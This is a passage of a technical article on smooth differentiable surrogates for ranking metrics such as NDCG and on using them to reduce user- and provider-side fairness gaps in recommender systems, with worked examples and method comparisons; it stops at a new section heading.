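# Smooth surrogates for ranking metrics and their use in training fairer recommender systems

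## What is a fairness gap in recommendations, and why can gradient descent not reduce it directly?

A recommender system picks a short list of items for each user from a large catalogue of, for example, films, songs, news articles or job adverts. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The system gives every item a numerical score that predicts how well the item suits the user, sorts the items from highest to lowest score, and shows the top of the list, commonly between 1 and 20 items because screens have little room.

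Recommendation lists can treat people unequally in two ways. Some users may get worse recommendations than others, and some sellers, artists or employers may have items near the top of many lists while others' items hardly appear. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier studies in which women and older users got less accurate film and music recommendations and minority items got less exposure. A fairness gap is a number that measures the size of such a difference. Researchers compute it from the sorted lists, and the sorting prevents gradient descent from reducing it directly.

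### How a recommender learns its scores

In matrix factorisation, one of the simplest models, the system stores a row of numbers for each user and another for each item. To get the score $s_{ui}$ of item $i$ for user $u$, it multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds up the products. The stored numbers are the model's parameters, and gradient descent finds good values for them in small steps. At each step, it calculates how much the loss (a single number that is high when the model does badly) would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If small changes to the parameters don't change the loss, gradient descent leaves them where they are.

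The training data are mostly clicks, purchases and views, which show what a user liked and leave open what the user disliked. One could label every untouched item 0 and train the model to predict 0 for it. But those are the very items the system must later rank, and a model that fitted the labels perfectly would score them all alike. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, trained on pairs instead. (The letters stand for Bayesian personalised ranking.) They took an item $i$ that user $u$ had chosen and an item $j$ that the user had not, and penalised the model unless $i$ scored well above $j$:

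$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BPR}} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(s_{ui}-s_{uj}) + c\,\lVert\Theta\rVert^2, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The last term keeps the parameters $\Theta$ small. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen item leads by 2 points, 0.69 if the two items tie, and 2.13 if the chosen item trails by 2. The slope with respect to the lead is $-(1-\sigma(x))$, or −0.12, −0.5 and −0.88 respectively. It is never zero, so gradient descent can always reduce a pair's loss by increasing the chosen item's lead.

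This formula is based on a simpler quantity, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Counting correct pairs requires a step function, which is 1 when the lead is positive and 0 otherwise, and so has no useful slope. Rendle and colleagues replaced it with $\ln\sigma$. This has worked well, and *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) still names BPR as its example of a standard recommendation loss. But BPR treats pairs with the same lead equally, whether they are at the top of the list or around position 3,000, where few users will look.

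### Two metrics and two gaps

Researchers judge the finished model by the top of its lists. They hide some of each user's choices during training and then check where those items land. Hit@K is 1 if an item the user wanted is among the first K, and 0 otherwise. NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on how high the item lands:

$$\mathrm{NDCG@}K=\frac{1}{\mathrm{IDCG@}K}\sum_{r=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{rel}_r}{\log_2(1+r)}$$

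Here $\mathrm{rel}_r$ is the relevance of the item at position $r$, and IDCG@K is the same sum for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1. For graded labels $y$, *ScoreStop* (Hines and Hines, 2026) uses $2^{y}-1$ as the relevance, which is 1 or 0 for yes-or-no labels. If a user wanted a single item, the list's NDCG is 1 if that item comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.50 if third, and 0 if it falls outside the first K.

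The user-side gap is the average of such a metric over one group of users minus the average over another:

$$\text{gap} = \overline{M}_{\text{group }0} - \overline{M}_{\text{group }1}$$

*Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems* (Yoo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition with the advantaged group as group 0, so a positive gap means that advantaged users get better lists. It compares men with women in the MovieLens film ratings, and buyers of small sizes with buyers of large sizes at the clothing shop ModCloth. The groups need not be demographic. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) divided Amazon customers by how much they had bought and, in another test, by the highest price they had paid.

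One likely source of a gap is the difference in group size. The MovieLens data contain 627,933 ratings from 4,330 men and 208,545 from 1,709 women, or about 145 ratings per man and 122 per woman. Men therefore supply three quarters of the terms in a loss that sums over interactions, so a model that minimises the total will mostly fit men's ratings.

In a small example, Ann is in group 0, Bea is in group 1, and the catalogue has five items from two providers.

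| Item | Provider | Score for Ann | Score for Bea |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | P | 2.0 (she wants it) | 1.8 |
| W | P | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| X | Q | 1.1 | 1.3 (she wants it) |
| Y | Q | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Z | Q | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both women see the order V, W, X, Y, Z. Ann's item comes first, so her NDCG@3 is 1. Bea's comes third, so her NDCG@3 is 0.50, and the user-side gap is 0.50. The gap in Hit@2 is 1, since Ann has a hit and Bea has none.

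The other kind of gap concerns providers and is measured in exposure, the attention an item receives from the positions where the system shows it. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the weight of a position as the fraction of users who examine it. A common substitute is the NDCG discount, which gives position $j$ the weight $1/\log_2(j+1)$. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) averages the weights of each group's items and takes the difference between two groups. In the example, P's items average (1 + 0.63)/2 = 0.82 and Q's average (0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39)/3 = 0.44, so the exposure gap is 0.38.

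The right size for the gap depends on the fairness rule. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes a rule under which exposure is proportional to average usefulness. P and Q each have one item that one of the women wants, but P has two items in total and Q has three. Under that rule, Q's average item should get two thirds of the exposure of P's, but it gets 54%. Under a rule of equal exposure, it should get 100%.

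### Should the gap between users be zero?

Many methods aim to bring the user-side gap to zero. The aim has critics, and they object for different reasons.

Some object that a developer can close the gap by harming the better-served user. In the example, moving V down to third place in Ann's list would cut the gap from 0.50 to 0, but Bea would gain nothing. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and argues that standard group measures encourage it. Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, add that users in most domains do not compete for good recommendations, so a good list for Ann takes nothing away from Bea. They see the inequality as a sign that the system fails some of its users, and argue that training to minimise the difference risks making users compete needlessly.

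Other approaches still consider groups but pursue a different goal. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a measure in the tradition of the philosopher John Rawls, in which inequality is acceptable and the goal is to raise the minimum. *Equity by Design* (2026) similarly uses an objective that concentrates on the worst-off groups, with a setting that controls how strongly it does so. Rampisela also cites an argument that paying customers should get better recommendations than non-paying ones.

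Zhang, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, depart most sharply from the goal of equal quality for everyone. Users supply the data from which the model learns, and some supply far more useful data than others. Holding everyone to equal quality may worsen recommendations for the best contributors and weaken their reason to contribute. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that a group that contributes more get recommendations at least as good, on average, as a group that contributes less, and that users within a group get similar quality. They estimate a user's contribution from the number of interactions, how well the model fits them early in training, and how strongly they change its parameters, all weighted equally.

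A model of incentives supports the proposal. Each of $N$ identical users chooses how much data to give, at a rising cost, and more data makes the whole system more accurate. If the users split the resulting quality equally, someone who gives a little more gets only $1/N$ of the improvement. Splitting it in proportion to contribution also gives that person a larger share of the whole, so everyone gives more and total accuracy rises.

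The algebra holds, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats recommendation quality as something to divide among users, a view Ekstrand and Pera reject. It also assumes identical users, who all contribute the same amount and receive the same quality, so it cannot show what happens to people who cannot contribute more. Zhang and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They want a minimum quality for everyone, since users may have little history because their account is new, their access is poor or they want privacy. They also offer the principle as a complement to protection for groups such as women, whose members cannot change their membership by clicking more.

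The experiments modestly support the proposal. With a neural recommender on the larger MovieLens set, an index of agreement between contribution and quality (0 to 1) rose from 0.631 to 0.668, with a spread of about 0.045 across five runs. NDCG@10 fell from 0.395 to 0.393.

The same gap can be unfair by one standard and fair by the other. Men in the MovieLens data give more ratings each, so a gap in their favour fails the test of equal quality but might pass a test of contribution. Wang and colleagues find no consensus on what fairness is, and measuring the gap will not produce one. The levelling-down case does show that a gap should be reported with both group averages, because a fall from 0.50 to 0 is good if Bea's list got better but bad if the only change was that Ann's got worse.

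### Why the slope is zero

Suppose a developer tries to shrink the gap by gradient descent. The natural step is to slightly raise Bea's score for X, the item she wants. The table shows how each gap changes when only that score changes. The last column gives the BPR loss on one of Bea's pairs, X against W.

| Bea's score for X | Bea's order | Gap in NDCG@3 | Gap in Hit@2 | Exposure gap | BPR loss, X against W |
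|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | V W X Y Z | 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.744 |
| 1.35 | V W X Y Z | 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.718 |
| 1.39 | V W X Y Z | 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.698 |
| 1.41 | V X W Y Z | 0.37 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.688 |
| 1.79 | V X W Y Z | 0.37 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.517 |
| 1.81 | X V W Y Z | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.509 |

As X's score rises from 1.30 to 1.39, the ranking stays the same. The metrics depend only on positions in the ranking, so all three gaps stay constant and their slopes are zero. Just past 1.40, X overtakes W and all three gaps jump. They then stay constant until X passes V at 1.80. At the jumps, the slope is undefined. The BPR loss, by contrast, falls steadily as X's score rises.

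*A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) states the general fact that two sets of scores that produce the same order have the same NDCG. For example, multiplying all of Bea's scores by ten would not change the NDCG. Hines and Hines describe NDCG as piecewise constant in the scores, with jumps where two scores tie.

The parameters affect the gap only through the scores, so by the chain rule the slope with respect to every parameter is zero as well. Giving fairness more weight in the training does not help, because any multiple of zero is zero.

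Averaging over many users does not help either. When one of the 1,709 women in MovieLens sees her item rise from third to second place, the average for women goes up by about 0.00008. The average changes in smaller jumps than a single user's score, but it is still constant between them, so the slope that gradient descent uses at the current parameter values is zero. One could estimate a slope by changing one parameter at a time by a larger amount and recomputing the lists. But a model with 64 numbers for each of 6,040 users and 3,706 items has about 624,000 parameters, so a single step would take that many evaluations.

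Flat metrics cause difficulties outside fairness too. Hines and Hines trained boosted decision trees, which add one small tree per round, on synthetic data. One stopping rule they tested ended training at the first round in which the loss on held-out data failed to improve. It ran for a median of 43 rounds on a regression task and 47 on a classification task, but stopped after 3 on the ranking task. They point out that NDCG can stay constant while the model's scores keep improving. This is consistent with the early stop, but the ranking task had only 20 held-out queries, so chance variation may also have contributed.

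### Changing the training or rearranging the lists

*A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) groups the ways around this problem by the stage at which they intervene. Developers can repair the data before training, change how the model learns (in-processing), or rearrange a trained model's lists (post-processing).

Post-processing can avoid the zero slope. The 2021 work on Amazon customers re-ranks finished lists under a limit on the gap. It treats the scores as fixed and searches over which items to show, so it doesn't need to differentiate the sorting step.

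In-processing meets the problem head on. Its usual form adds a fairness loss to the recommendation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}$$

The fairness weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. If $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}$ were the real gap, gradient descent would train the same model as it would without that term. Yoo and colleagues therefore build the fairness loss from a smooth function of the scores that stands in for the ranking metric. Zhang and colleagues use a cruder method. They define fairness by NDCG but train on differences in the ordinary prediction loss between groups, which have a usable gradient but only loosely track positions in the list.

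The two approaches can overlap. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) corrects scores after they are produced to even out exposure among providers, much like post-processing. But it learns the corrections by minimising a loss that includes NDCG, so it too has to replace the sort with a smooth approximation.

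## How is a ranking metric made smooth?

An item's position is one plus the number of items that outscore it, so it changes only in whole steps. Researchers smooth it in two main ways. They either let each comparison between two items count partly, which gives the item a fractional position, or spread each item over several positions with a table of weights. In both cases, the smooth surrogate approaches the real metric as the smoothing temperature goes to zero.

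The two can be far apart before then. For example, a user has five candidate items with scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and wants the first. Its real position is 1, so Hit@1 and NDCG are both 1.

### Soft positions

Written as a formula, the position of item $i$ is

$$\pi_i = 1+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[s_j>s_i]$$

where the bracket is 1 if $j$ outscores $i$ and 0 otherwise. Qin, Liu and Li (2009), in *A general approximation framework for direct optimization of information retrieval measures*, replaced this step with the same sigmoid that BPR uses:

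$$\hat\pi_i = 1+\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(\alpha\,(s_j-s_i)\big)$$

The steepness $\alpha$ is the inverse of the temperature. An item scored far above $i$ adds almost 1 to $i$'s position, an item scored far below adds almost 0, and an item with the same score adds a half.

At steepness 1, the wanted item's soft position is 1 + 0.27 + 3 × 0.12 = 1.63, compared with 1.00005 at steepness 10. Also at steepness 1, the item that scores 1 gets 2.54, and the three items that score 0 get 3.61 each. The five soft positions add up to 15, the same as the real positions 1 to 5, because each comparison splits exactly one point between two items. Smoothing therefore pulls items toward the middle of the list, so those at the top look worse placed than they are and those at the bottom look better placed.

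In return, the flat stretches now have a slope. When the score of Bea's item X rises from 1.30 to 1.35, its soft position at steepness 1 falls from 2.77 to 2.73, so the gradient used in training reflects the improvement.

The ordinary NDCG formula adds up relevance position by position. Qin and colleagues rewrote it as a sum over items, so that the soft position could take the place of the real one:

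$$\widehat{\mathrm{NDCG}}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{IDCG}}\sum_i\frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\hat\pi_i)}$$

This surrogate is called ApproxNDCG, and in the five-item example it equals $1/\log_2 2.63$, or 0.72. The approximation can be much closer. In an example from Qin and colleagues with five documents and a steepness of 100, the largest error in a position is about 0.001, and it comes from two documents whose scores differ by only 0.07.

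A metric with a cut-off, such as Hit@K or NDCG@K, needs a second sigmoid to decide softly whether the item is inside the first K:

$$\mathbf{1}[\pi_i\le K]\;\approx\;\sigma\big(\beta\,(K+0.5-\hat\pi_i)\big)$$

The extra half puts the threshold midway between position K and the next one. In the example, the true Hit@1 is 1, but the soft Hit@1 is 0.47 with $\beta=1$ and drops to 0.22 with $\beta=10$. The sharper cut-off increases the error because the soft position, 1.63, is above the threshold of 1.5. It helps only if the comparisons are sharp enough to bring the soft position below the threshold. With $\alpha=3$, the soft position is 1.05, and $\beta=10$ then gives 0.99. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021), in *NeuralNDCG*, object to ApproxNDCG because errors compound in this way when one approximation feeds into another. They also warn that the sigmoid's gradient can vanish.

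An older method gets to soft positions by way of random noise. Taylor, Guiver and colleagues (2008), in *SoftRank*, treated each score as the centre of a bell curve, so that any item has some chance of beating any other. To find the distribution of an item's position, start with the item alone in first place and bring in the others one at a time. Each newcomer pushes it down one place with the probability that the newcomer wins. The surrogate is the average NDCG over the resulting distribution. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 1, the second item beats the wanted one with probability 0.24 and each of the last three does so with probability 0.08. The wanted item then stays first with probability 0.76 × 0.92³, or 0.59. (This treats the four contests as independent, which is not quite right, because the wanted item's own noise affects all of them.)

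SoftRank's computation grows with $n^3$, because for each of $n$ items it adds up to $n$ other items and updates up to $n$ positions each time. ApproxNDCG needs at most $n^2$ comparisons, and in recommendation it can need far fewer because items with zero relevance drop out of the sum. For a MovieLens user with one relevant film, it needs 3,705 comparisons, whereas computing the positions of all 3,706 films would take about 13.7 million.

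Neither method makes the problem easy to optimise, because NDCG has many local optima and a close approximation has them too. Qin and colleagues therefore trained from several random starting points and kept the best result.

### Soft permutation matrices

The result of a sort can also be written as a permutation matrix, a square table with a row for each position and a column for each item. It has a 1 where an item occupies a position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the matrix $P$ by the column of gains $g_i = 2^{y_i}-1$ puts the gains in ranked order, so

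$$\mathrm{NDCG@}K=\frac{1}{\mathrm{IDCG@}K}\sum_{r=1}^{K}\frac{[P\,g]_r}{\log_2(1+r)}$$

A soft permutation matrix replaces the ones and zeros of an ordinary permutation matrix with weights between 0 and 1. The cut-off no longer needs its own sigmoid, because the metric uses only the first K rows.

Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, introduced the most widely used recipe for such a matrix, NeuralSort. Row $r$ is

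$$\hat P_{r,\cdot}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(n+1-2r)\,s-A\mathbf{1}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, and $A\mathbf{1}$ contains the sum of each item's absolute score differences from all the others. The softmax exponentiates each entry and divides by the total, so every row adds up to 1.

As a score $x$ increases, the expression $(n+1-2r)x-\sum_k|x-s_k|$ changes with slope $1+2(m-r)$, where $m$ is the number of items scoring above $x$. The slope is positive while at least $r$ items are above $x$ and negative afterwards, so the expression peaks exactly at the $r$-th highest score. Taking the maximum of each row would therefore give the real sort. NeuralSort takes a softmax instead, which also gives some weight to the items with lower values in that row.

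In the example, the first row before the softmax is 1, 0, −3, −3, −3. After the softmax, the wanted item's weight in that row is a soft Hit@1, which equals 0.40 at temperature 3, 0.70 at temperature 1 and 0.99995 at temperature 0.1. The whole matrix at temperature 1 is:

| Position | Wanted item (score 2) | Item with score 1 | Each item with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
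| 3 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Column total | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.12 |

The effect of the temperature $\tau$ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score is equivalent to halving $\tau$. It also depends on the length of the list, because the entries inside the softmax grow with $n$. In *PiRank*, Swezey, Grover and colleagues (2020) used a temperature of 1,000 in their main benchmark, with lists of 200 documents. A temperature of 0.1 is sharp for these five scores, but it may not be for another model's scores.

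The column totals reveal a flaw. Every position hands out a total weight of 1, but items do not receive equal totals: the wanted item fills 0.86 of a position and each of the worst items fills 1.12. Items with a total above 1 count too much in the metric and the others too little. In the example the surrogate NDCG is only 0.80. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski illustrate the distortion with six documents whose relevance labels, in ranked order, are 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, NeuralSort turns these into 3.39, 2.98, 2.50, 2.02, 1.61 and 1.28, which add up to 13.78 instead of 14. (The paper prints a total of 10.388, which leaves out the first value.)

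NeuralNDCG, Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski's surrogate, corrects the column totals with Sinkhorn scaling. It divides each column by its total, then each row by its new total, and repeats until all the totals are close to 1 or 30 rounds have passed. In the five-item example, this raises the wanted item's first-place weight from 0.70 to 0.76 and the surrogate NDCG from 0.80 to 0.91. They also found that the unscaled surrogate behaves oddly near the points where the real NDCG jumps, and that scaling smooths this out.

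A matrix whose rows and columns all add up to 1 is doubly stochastic. The property has a price, as this table of Swezey and colleagues shows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.9&0.1\\0.5&0.01&0.49\\0.5&0.09&0.41\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row and column of this matrix adds up to 1, yet the first item has the largest weight in both the second and the third position. Choosing the item with the largest weight for each position would therefore list the first item twice and omit the third. NeuralSort's matrices avoid this as long as no scores tie, because the largest weight in each row belongs to a different item. In *SoftSort*, Prillo and Eisenschlos (2020) consider the column totals inessential to soft sorting. That is reasonable for recovering an order, but the totals matter more for measuring exposure, because an item that fills 1.12 positions receives attention that no real list could give it.

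PiRank reduces the computation and leaves the columns unchanged. NDCG@K uses only the first K rows, but each NeuralSort row still requires the differences between all pairs of items. Swezey and colleagues therefore sort in stages, like a knockout tournament. For example, with K = 2 and the scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 advance from the first three, 0.7 and 0.4 advance from the other three, and the final round picks 0.7 and 0.5. At a positive temperature, the values that advance are blends of scores, and the method multiplies the matrices from each round to trace the blends back to the original items.

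For $L$ items and $d$ rounds, the computation grows as $L^{1+1/d}+(d-1)K^2L$. With 1,000 items in three rounds and K = 1, that is about 12,000 units of work, against 1,000,000 for a single sort. With K = 10 it is 210,000, so the advantage is much smaller at the list lengths that recommenders use. Swezey and colleagues confirmed the speed-up on synthetic data with K = 1. Their main benchmark used a single round, so it did not test how the tournament affects ranking quality.

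Two simpler recipes avoid the pairwise sums. SoftSort first performs an ordinary sort, then gives each item a weight in row $r$ that depends on how far its score is from the $r$-th highest score:

$$\hat P_{r,i}\propto\exp\!\left(-\,|s_{[r]}-s_i|/\tau\right)$$

Thonet, Cinar and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothI*, fill the positions in order. The first row is an ordinary softmax over the scores. For each later row, they multiply an item's score by a factor that shrinks if the item already has a large weight in an earlier row, and take the softmax again:

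$$I_i^{r}\propto\exp\!\Big(\alpha\,s_i\prod_{l=1}^{r-1}\big(1-I_i^{l}-\delta\big)\Big)$$

The small constant $\delta$, between 0 and 0.5, further reduces the weight of items already selected in earlier rows. K rows take K softmaxes, so the computation grows only as $Kn$. The recursion made gradients unstable in pilot experiments, and Thonet and colleagues fixed this by treating the product as a constant when they compute the gradient.

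SoftSort and SmoothI have the same first row, which gives the wanted item a weight of 0.56 at temperature 1. SmoothI's later rows can change when the same constant is added to every score, although this does not change a real ranking. The method requires positive scores, and Thonet and colleagues point out that one can add any constant to make them positive. Adding 1 to the example's scores, with $\delta=0.1$, correctly gives the item that originally scored 1 the most weight for second place. Adding 10 gives the three worst items the most weight, because the multiplication now takes more from a high score than its original lead. A higher $\alpha$ corrects this, but a developer who shifts the scores without adjusting $\alpha$ may train on the wrong order.

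The methods also treat relevance differently. PiRank and NeuralNDCG average the gains $2^y-1$, whereas SmoothI averages the labels $y$ and then converts the average to a gain. For a wanted item with a weight of 0.56, the first position contributes 0.56 by the first calculation and 0.48 by the second.

### Sorting by soft swaps

One can also smooth the steps of a sorting algorithm instead of its result. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons between pairs of positions, each of which swaps the two values if they are in the wrong order. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Sorting Networks for Scalable Sorting and Ranking Supervision*, made each swap partial. When values $a$ and $b$ meet, the position meant for the larger one receives

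$$\sigma(\alpha(a-b))\,a+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha(a-b))\big)\,b$$

and the other position receives the rest. At steepness 1, a comparison of 2 with 1 yields 1.73 and 1.27.

Each partial swap is a 2 × 2 matrix whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Products of such matrices keep that property, so the network produces a doubly stochastic matrix without Sinkhorn rounds. This is why *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* uses a sorting network to compute provider exposure.

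The simplest network, odd-even sort, compares neighbours and needs $n$ layers for $n$ items. A bitonic network repeatedly merges sorted stretches and needs $\tfrac12\log_2 n\,(\log_2 n+1)$ layers, which is 55 for 1,024 items. Depth matters for the gradients as well as the cost. Close values blur together at each comparison, and distant values pass on almost no gradient. Petersen and colleagues countered both effects by pushing every difference toward −1 or +1 before applying the sigmoid:

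$$\varphi(x)=\frac{x}{|x|^{\lambda}+\epsilon}$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strong the push is, not the fairness weight. Networks of up to 21 layers, enough for 64 items, could work without the adjustment, but deeper ones needed it to perform well. With it, training was stable on sets of up to 1,024 images of numbers.

The choice of sigmoid has a less obvious effect. The real minimum of 0 and $x$ is 0 for any positive $x$. With the ordinary sigmoid at steepness 1, the soft minimum is 0.27 at $x=1$ but 0.14 at $x=3$, so raising an input can lower an output, and the gradient can point the wrong way. Petersen (2022), in *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms*, describes a family of sigmoids that avoid this and also keep the error bounded. The provider-fairness method uses one built from the arctangent:

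$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\beta x)+\frac12$$

With $\beta=1$, the soft minimum rises from 0.25 at $x=1$ to 0.31 at $x=3$ and never falls. The arctangent also flattens more slowly than the ordinary sigmoid, and at a difference of 10 its slope is about 70 times as large.

Unlike NeuralSort and soft positions, soft networks give outputs that depend on the order in which the items enter. For example, when an odd-even network with ordinary sigmoids at steepness 1 sorts the scores 2, 1 and 0, the best item's first-place weight is 0.56 if the scores enter from highest to lowest and 0.62 if they enter in reverse. The difference vanishes as the swaps sharpen, but at moderate steepness two users with identical scores can get different surrogate metrics because of the order in which the catalogue is stored.

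### Faster operators and learned metrics

Recent work has reduced the computation needed for soft positions. *LapSum* (Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum of soft comparisons as ApproxNDCG but replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative Laplace distribution, which is $\tfrac12e^{x}$ for negative $x$ and $1-\tfrac12e^{-x}$ for positive $x$. With this change, the wanted item in the example has a soft position of 1.39 at scale 1.

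Since $e^{a-b} = e^{a}e^{-b}$, one can sort the scores and keep a running total along the list instead of comparing every pair. The time for $n$ items, including the derivatives, then grows as $n\log n$, like an ordinary sort, and the memory grows as $n$.

LapSum also handles a cut-off without a second approximation. It uses a closed formula to find the threshold $b$ at which the soft comparisons of all items with $b$ add up to exactly K. These comparisons are the weights for being in the first K. For K = 1 in the example, the threshold is 1.87 and the wanted item's weight is 0.56. Because the weights always add up to K, the surrogate never assigns more places than the list has. Differences between successive thresholds give a complete doubly stochastic matrix.

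*SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) puts many of these operators into two software libraries and times them on the same hardware. The libraries also include two families of operators based on geometry. One treats sorting as an optimal transport problem, in which mass moves from the scores to a row of fixed points, and smooths the solution. The other finds the point nearest to the scores among all weighted averages of possible rankings. It can run in $n\log n$ time but gives only soft positions or sorted values, not a matrix.

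| Method | Output | Growth of cost with $n$ items |
|---|---|---|
| SoftRank | Distribution over positions | $n^3$ |
| ApproxNDCG | Soft positions | $n^2$ |
| NeuralSort, SoftSort | Matrix with rows that add up to 1 | $n^2$ |
| NeuralNDCG | Doubly stochastic matrix | $n^2$ per Sinkhorn round |
| SmoothI | First K rows | $Kn$ |
| Bitonic network | Sorted values or doubly stochastic matrix | $n\log^2 n$ swaps |
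| LapSum | Soft positions or first-K weights | $n\log n$ |

For 4,096 values on a consumer graphics card, a forward and backward pass took 1.0 milliseconds with the bitonic network, 16 with SoftSort and 37 with NeuralSort. The network was only about four times slower than an exact sort. These times are for computing only the sorted values. Computing the full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights would take longer, but NDCG does not need it, because one can apply the same partial swaps to the relevances as to the scores.

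The libraries also support straight-through estimation, which computes the loss with the exact sort and the gradient with the soft one. Swezey and colleagues trained PiRank this way. The reported loss is the exact metric, but the direction of each training step still comes from the surrogate. Paulus and colleagues found that if a loss multiplies two quantities and the developer applies the technique to each separately, an exact value of zero in one removes the gradient of the other. The item-by-item form of NDCG@K multiplies a discount by a cut-off. For an item outside the first K, the exact cut-off is 0, so the discount's gradient disappears. Applying the technique once, to the whole product, avoids the problem.

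*LearnDCG* (Saliminabi and colleagues, 2026) keeps ApproxNDCG's soft positions but learns their steepness along with the ranking model. It also learns two constants that NDCG normally fixes at 2: the base $b_g$ of the gain $b_g^{\,y}-1$ and the base $b_d$ of the logarithm in the discount.

In the printed formulas, the discount base $b_d$ has no effect on the loss. Changing the base of a logarithm multiplies every discount by the same number, and that number cancels because NDCG divides by the best possible DCG, which Saliminabi and colleagues compute with the same base. They report that the discount parameter settled at values from about 1.80 to 2.15 across five splits of a dataset, and take this as a sign that the loss adapts to the data. Either their code differs from the formulas or this variation made no difference. The gain base also cancels when labels are binary, as with clicks. For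 most recommendation data, LearnDCG would therefore be equivalent to ApproxNDCG with a learned steepness.

### Losses that bound the metric or share its optimum

In *Revisiting Approximate Metric Optimization in the Age of Deep Neural Networks*, Bruch, Zoghi and colleagues (2019) describe most ranking losses as loosely related to a metric or as bounds on it, rather than as approximations of it. The framework of Qin and colleagues is a notable exception.

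The softmax loss is the clearest example of a smooth loss that bounds a ranking metric. It is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the wanted item's share of the softmax over all scores. If the wanted item is in position $r$, then $r-1$ other items have at least as large a share, so $p$ is at most $1/r$. NDCG for a single wanted item is $1/\log_2(1+r)$, which is at least $1/r$. So $p$ is a lower bound on NDCG, and reducing the loss raises that bound. In the five-item example, $p$ is 0.56 and NDCG is 1.

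*NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (Pu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) relies on a further property, consistency. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores that minimise a consistent loss also rank the items in the order that maximises DCG. The softmax loss is consistent, and the paper uses its Taylor expansion to derive squared losses that are also consistent. With a squared loss, training can alternate between solving exactly for all user parameters and for all item parameters, instead of taking many small gradient steps. On recommendation and link-prediction data, these losses matched or beat the softmax loss in ranking quality and converged much faster.

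Consistency guarantees nothing about a finite dataset, and some metrics have no loss that is both convex and consistent. Thonet and colleagues cite proofs that this is true of mean average precision, another common ranking metric. They prefer approximations, whose accuracy the developer can control with a setting, and accept that training may end in a local optimum.

Experiments on search data have not settled which approach ranks better. The table gives NDCG@10, multiplied by 100, from tests by Swezey and colleagues (2020) and Saliminabi and colleagues (2026). WEB10K is a smaller release of WEB30K. The softmax row shows the standard softmax loss in the 2020 tests and ListNet, a close relative, in the 2026 tests. The NeuralSort row shows PiRank in the 2020 tests and NeuralNDCG in the 2026 tests.

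| Loss | WEB30K, 2020 | Yahoo, 2020 | WEB10K, 2026 | Yahoo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax type | 38.2 | 70.4 | 42.5 | 75.8 |
| ApproxNDCG | 43.4 | 73.6 | 27.6 | 70.9 |
| Built on NeuralSort | 44.6 | 73.8 | 42.0 | 73.1 |
| LearnDCG | – | – | 45.5 | 76.8 |

In 2020 the approximations clearly beat the softmax loss. In 2026 ListNet beat both fixed approximations on these two datasets, and only LearnDCG did better. Different models probably explain part of the reversal, since Swezey and colleagues used a plain three-layer network and Saliminabi and colleagues used a transformer. The 2026 score of 27.64 for ApproxNDCG on WEB10K may also be a misprint, because a separate table in *LearnDCG* lists 37.64 for the version with fixed constants, which should be equivalent to ApproxNDCG and has exactly the same scores on the other three datasets. Even at 37.64, ApproxNDCG would still be behind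 ListNet.

A softmax loss is a reasonable choice for a developer who only wants good lists, but a fairness gap needs values on the metric's own scale. Suppose three items score 2, 1 and 0 and the user wants the last one, so the real NDCG is 0.50. At temperature 1, ApproxNDCG is 0.54 and the softmax loss is 2.4; at temperature 0.1, they are 0.50 and 20. Lowering the temperature further brings ApproxNDCG closer to the real NDCG, while the softmax loss grows without limit. The difference between two groups' average softmax losses can therefore be very large even though the difference in NDCG is at most 1, and a few badly served users can dominate it.

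## How is a gap in quality between user groups turned into a training loss?

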